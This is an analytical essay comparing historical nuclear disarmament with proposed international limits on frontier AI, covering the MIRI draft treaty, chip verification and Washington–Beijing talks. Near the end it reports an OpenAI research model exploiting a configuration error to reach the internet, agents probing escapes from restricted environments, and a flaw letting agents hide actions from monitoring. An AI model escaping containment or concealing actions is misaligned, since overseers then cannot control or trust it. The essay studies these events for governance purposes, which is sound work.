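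The abolition of the slave trade is the closest parallel to giving up nuclear weapons, as campaigners defeated a profitable industry and widely held beliefs during a war with France. But Britain could stop trading slaves without becoming easier to invade, whereas a state that gives up its deterrent may fear that it will be. Egeland accepts a similar objection to the comparison with landmines and cluster munitions, because governments rarely considered them as vital as nuclear weapons and banning them seldom cost arms makers much.

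### Whether stigma is necessary

Egeland concludes that disarmament requires stigma, a widespread sense that owning the weapon is shameful. He finds that it preceded every change he examines, including President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, which followed sharp criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam. He considers political upheaval and a reduced threat helpful but not necessary.

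If stigma was necessary for states to give up nuclear weapons, it must be present in every case, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. Libya is the best candidate for a counterexample. Gaddafi faced no public campaign against nuclear weapons, and the evidence about his decision concerns sanctions, trade and fear of attack. The sanctions punished Libya for terrorism as well as for weapons, so they can't be read simply as an expression of nuclear stigma. If any foreign pressure counts as stigma, the claim becomes almost impossible to test.

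Scholars disagree about the facts in South Africa's case. Egeland writes that opposition to nuclear weapons was central to the movement against apartheid. Long and Grillot find hardly any debate about the weapons, but they looked mainly at white society. Both accounts can be right, because the ANC opposed the bomb, while the ministers who scrapped it answered to white voters who did not know it existed. Those ministers faced stigma mostly from abroad, and more because of apartheid than because of the weapons.

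Even if stigma is necessary for disarmament, it may explain little about which states disarm, or when. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have faced the same international norm and kept their bombs. Egeland's partial answer is that the NPT shields the five recognised nuclear powers from stigma by giving them a legitimate status. That might explain why Britain and France have kept their weapons, but not why the four nuclear states outside that group have.

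### Whether states disarm alone

Egeland's second main finding is that change, apart from American and Russian arms control, has always come through unilateral, domestic action. South Africa and the Belarusian parliament's 1993 vote fit this finding. Ukraine, Libya, Argentina and Brazil do not fit it well. Ukraine traded its warheads for reactor fuel in stages, Libya bargained for an end to American sanctions, and Argentina and Brazil opened their plants on the same terms as each other. These decisions were domestic only in the sense that a national government took each of them, which is also true of any decision to join a treaty.

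The finding is more convincing against the view Egeland wants to refute, that nuclear states can disarm only if they all do so together. Kazakhstan first said it would stay nuclear as long as Russia did, but it dropped that condition within months. None of the seven states waited for the established powers to disarm. Bourdais Park and Chung take a middle position, comparing South Africa with the three post-Soviet states and attributing the four decisions to structural change in world politics and domestic pressure to create or change a regime, which reinforced each other. Their account fits the early 1990s well but does little to explain why Belarus moved so much faster than Ukraine.

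### The motives state by state

The table below gives a judgement of each motive's role in each state's decision. A motive is "decisive" if the state would probably have kept its weapons or program for some years longer without it, "contributing" if it made the decision easier or quicker, and "absent" if there is no good evidence that it influenced the decision. "Pressure and reward" includes sanctions, payments, isolation and fear of attack.

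No state has a decisive mark for low threat, because a government that feels safe can still keep its weapons, as Britain and France have done. The marks for South Africa are the least certain, because the threat receded, its isolation eased and a new president took office at about the same time.

| State | Low or falling threat | Alliance | Pressure and reward | Domestic politics and economic opening | Norms and stigma | Main grounds |
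|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Contributing | Absent | Decisive | Decisive | Contributing | De Klerk wanted to end isolation and ordered a review within two weeks of his election |
| Ukraine | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | It needed loans and reactor fuel, and Washington refused a guarantee |
| Belarus | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Chernobyl had turned the country against nuclear technology; aid came after the vote |
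| Kazakhstan | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | It sought American investment and had just joined a security treaty with Russia |
| Libya | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Absent | It wanted American sanctions lifted, and its program was failing |
| Argentina | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Absent | Elected presidents needed investors; the country had long rejected the NPT |
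| Brazil | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Absent | As for Argentina, with a slower loss of military influence |
| West Germany | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | It depended on the Western alliance; protest added pressure |
| South Korea | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Absent | Absent | It relied on American protection against North Korea |
| Taiwan | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Absent | Absent | It relied on American support against China |
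| Sweden | Absent | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | A public campaign isolated supporters of the bomb during a Soviet buildup |

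## Whether AI capability could be negotiated away

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) before companies build systems that nobody can control. The nuclear cases seem to support them. States have given up a dangerous capability they held, some through a bargain or by inspecting each other. Outsiders could check the result, and it lasted. If AI is similar in these respects for the states that matter, governments could negotiate away AI capability too.

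Each claim this argument makes about nuclear states is true of some state, but no single state fits all of them. South Africa dismantled a working arsenal, and its uranium is still under inspection 35 years later, but it did not give up the bombs through negotiation. Ukraine and Libya did negotiate, but Ukraine could not fire its missiles and Libya could not enrich uranium. Argentina and Brazil opened their enrichment plants to each other and kept them running. None of these states negotiated away a complete, working capability, as the United States and China would if they agreed to get rid of their most advanced AI systems, though most proposals would require less than that.

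### Chips, weights and methods

Companies train an advanced AI system by running a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well. The final numbers, called model weights, hold what the system has learned and are stored in a file. Training requires the computing power, or compute, of thousands of specialised chips, as well as people who know the methods.

Compute is the part of AI capability most like fissile material, because the chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of AI. They note that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making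 the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes a machine critical to producing them.

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Nobody can explain a missing chip as residue in the pipes or badly measured waste. But the same chips can run an existing AI system for customers (inference) or train a more powerful one, just as an enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how the chips are used as well as count them.

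Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent because they can be copied. Ukraine no longer had its warheads once the last of them reached Russia in 1996, but a government that deletes its model weights may have kept a copy. Inspectors cannot rule this out, and the IAEA had the same difficulty with Libya's electronic documents. Companies have also published the weights of many systems for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these, so they would instead ban further large-scale training of them, because it takes many chips.

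Knowledge of AI methods is more widespread than knowledge of bomb design, though few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. If the core group's skills are partly tacit, a long halt would erode them. Researchers would lose them more slowly because they publish many of their methods and could use similar skills in permitted work. AI systems can also write software and help with research, so some expertise would survive in the model weights after the experts had left.

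### Who would have to agree

South Africa's bombs earned nothing and Ukraine could not afford to keep its missiles working, whereas AI systems are commercial products that bring in large revenues. Solingen argued that exporters and investors press a government to drop a nuclear program because it endangers trade. Exporters and investors own the AI programs, so many of them would resist giving them up. Scher and colleagues' proposal would reduce this conflict by letting existing AI services continue, but the companies would still lose the growth their investors expect.

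De Klerk could order an end to the weapons program because the state owned Armscor, but the most advanced American AI systems belong to private companies. Governments do restrict private industry to comply with treaties, and Scher and colleagues cite American laws on chemical weapons and on substances that damage the ozone layer. Their draft would leave chips in private hands, under inspection. Some company leaders might welcome a limit that applied to everyone. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

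The hardest difference to overcome is that the leading AI states are great powers, and none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal. Outside pressure and reward were probably decisive for South Africa, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Libya, but only the United States and China are strong enough to influence each other that way. They would have to be motivated more by fear of the technology itself. Belarus is the nearest nuclear example, because Chernobyl had turned the country against nuclear technology, but it was giving up missiles it could not fire and did not want.

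Researchers disagree about how much to fear AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Finke's plan assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the agreement they propose.

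The United States and China would both have to take part, and eventually so would all other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. To attract other states, the draft would let only members buy AI chips freely and run them under inspection. The NPT similarly promises peaceful nuclear energy to states that renounce nuclear weapons.

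Great powers have sometimes agreed to destroy finished weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START required Washington and Moscow to phase out thousands of warheads each. The naval limits ended after several parties had broken them and Japan had given notice to leave. Under both treaties, every party kept a powerful force and the means to build more, so they are good precedents for capping AI capability but poor ones for giving it up.

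### Cap, halt or rollback

An agreement could ask for three quite different things, and the nuclear precedents differ for each.

| | What states would do | Nearest nuclear precedent | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Limit the size of new training runs while research continues | The 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons | Finke, as the assumption behind his plan |
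| Halt | Limit training and also stop research that would make AI more capable | North Korea's freeze of 1994–2002 | Scher and colleagues |
| Rollback | Destroy chips or withdraw existing systems | South Africa's dismantling | Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and decided against it |

Finke writes that a cap on compute "will not pause AI development", because better data and better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can produce. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times the proposed limit. The draft would not remove any existing capability, because current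 systems could stay in use, though nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. They cite an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the ceiling would match one that had taken nine times as much compute at the start, or about three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. After a little over four years, a result that once took 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in about a week, and under the draft, anyone could own sixteen without inspection.

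They therefore propose to ban or control research into better training methods and more efficient chips, while allowing work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. They admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Enforcing these restrictions would be much harder for a government than counting chips, because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new method.

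*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also favours a halt. They would first build the technical and legal means to restrict AI, which they call an "off switch", and use it later.

Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas with the chips intact it could quickly start training a forbidden system. They decided to keep the chips because they are valuable and because they believe inspectors can monitor them. In the terms used for nuclear latency, the draft would make a return to forbidden training visible but would not slow it. North Korea's freeze had the same weakness, since it left the reactor and its fuel in place.

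Neither proposal would limit AI permanently. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can show that more advanced systems are safe, which they think could take decades. Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice, a figure he based on the fastest that a large data centre has been built so far. A state outside the agreement might need only that long to catch up, and members would want time to respond.

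A temporary agreement to limit AI would not have to last as long as South Africa's renunciation, but its members would have to agree on when the danger had passed. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined when its purpose would be fulfilled and it could end. He warns that AI companies would work hard to satisfy whatever condition governments chose, whether or not it made AI safer. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

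### What inspectors could and could not check

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power consumption. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could easily find those with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

By their estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 would need about 12 days. Larger clusters lose some speed per chip, but a hidden stock of roughly 1,000 chips could break the limit before an inspector was likely to hear of it. That is 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre. One such run would probably not be a catastrophe, since Scher and colleagues chose the ceiling because they expected systems below it to be harmless with 2025 methods. The danger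 would grow if a state hid many more chips or found better methods.

The draft would give states only 120 days to list every cluster with more power than 16 H100s and move it into declared facilities, and they would have to update the list every 90 days. For training runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and agree in writing. This is close to the reciprocal inspection that Argentina and Brazil accepted, though both countries were far from having a bomb when inspections began.

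The draft is weak on searches for undeclared sites. Either country could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has no such veto. Both governments could still act on what their own intelligence services found, but the inspectors could not settle a dispute about a hidden site.

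Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted uses of chips from forbidden training. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could be limited to running existing systems. Devices built into the chips might eventually report how the chips are used without an inspector having to visit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that devices able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would station inspectors on site or have the chips switched off. Baker and colleagues' 2025 report on verifying AI agreements proposes six layers of checks.

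The draft depends on a judgement from August 2025 that may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer merely by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that monitoring what systems do would be harder and might become impossible. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI had found previously unknown software flaws during security tests, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Finding software flaws is different from designing better AI, but it shows that running an existing system can be dangerous. A treaty drafted now would probably need stricter rules on use than the 2025 draft has.

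### The argument that agreement cannot work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, that people cannot simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected that within a few years of the leader, several other groups could build a system capable of killing everyone, and that one careless group would be enough to cause this. He concluded that whoever first has a powerful AI that reliably does what its makers intend must use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. He called this a "pivotal act" and gave destroying the world's AI chips as a deliberately simplified example.

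The nuclear record partly supports this. The NPT helped keep the number of nuclear states far below early forecasts, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. Scher and colleagues make the same point, and argue that one superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Four failures in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be useless for AI if the world could not recover from the first failure.

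Two other AI safety researchers criticised the idea of a pivotal act in 2022. Andrew Critch argued that a company known to be planning one would frighten its rivals and make the race more dangerous. He thought many institutions acting together could achieve the same result as a pivotal act. Paul Christiano doubted that any single act had to be decisive. He argued that trustworthy AI could reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

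History also gives reason to doubt that a leader would act. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet program. A pivotal act would require someone to build a powerful AI that reliably obeys its makers, and Yudkowsky himself thinks nobody is close to that. He has since called for an international halt, which the MIRI draft would establish.

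The draft partly resembles the pivotal act, because Article XII would allow members to sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort, including in countries that never joined. One member could decide on such an attack alone, but it would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended and face a review by the Executive Council. A company that carried out a pivotal act would be under no such rules. The article also forbids members to use an attack as a pretext for regime change. This would reassure a ruler who remembers what happened to Gaddafi only if he believed members would obey it, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

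Much of the disagreement depends on how long an agreement has to hold. An agreement with a 5% chance of failing each year would have a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵) and a 36% chance of lasting twenty (0.95²⁰). Five years would be worth having if researchers could use them to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that researchers could count on doing so in that time, so they ask for a halt that could last decades, which would be more likely to break down.

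Supporters of a halt use parts of the history of nuclear rollback. Scher and colleagues cite the UN's destruction of Iraq's weapons programs after 1991, the inspections that Taiwan accepts although it is outside the NPT, and a centre, founded in 1994 as an outgrowth of Nunn–Lugar, that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. They treat these as evidence that governments can set up such arrangements, but caution that precedent does not show they will work for AI. Finke cites North Korea's disputed withdrawal from the NPT as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement, unless some state outside it could realistically catch up. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument relied mainly on the spread of chips and methods.

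### A pause at OpenAI

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable systems. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these systems on 1 October.

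For those 11 days, OpenAI's halt was stricter than the MIRI draft in one respect, because it also covered running existing systems inside the company. But OpenAI kept its chips, weights and staff, and decided for itself when to start again. The halt is weak evidence about whether states could agree to stop, since nobody negotiated it and no rival had to do the same. But it shows that a company will interrupt valuable work when it distrusts its own safeguards, and that a short pause leaves the capability intact.

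The role of outsiders is more useful as a guide to inspection. Two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A treaty would have to give inspectors the right to return and check such repairs, which a voluntary review does not.

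### The talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI. The two governments agreed "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced systems before release and of keeping those systems under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

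Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But the same day Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

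None of these commitments caps, halts or rolls back AI capabilities. The military commitment restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to make it more capable, and there is no mention of inspectors in the announcements. The dialogue most resembles the 1980 agreement between Argentina and Brazil, which gave their nuclear agencies a reason to meet but no right to inspect. The two countries took another eleven years to agree on inspections. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, so the talks could become the first stage of a plan like theirs. They worry about how long this would take, because chips spread and methods improve while governments talk.

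Argentina and Brazil moved towards inspection partly because both resented foreign controls on nuclear technology. In the case of AI, the United States imposes such controls on China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead, and that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If that industry catches up, inspectors would have to watch a second supply chain, and the plan to track chips would benefit less from the small number of manufacturers. Trump and Xi planned to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with cuts in import duties and the fate of a tariff truce still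 to be settled.
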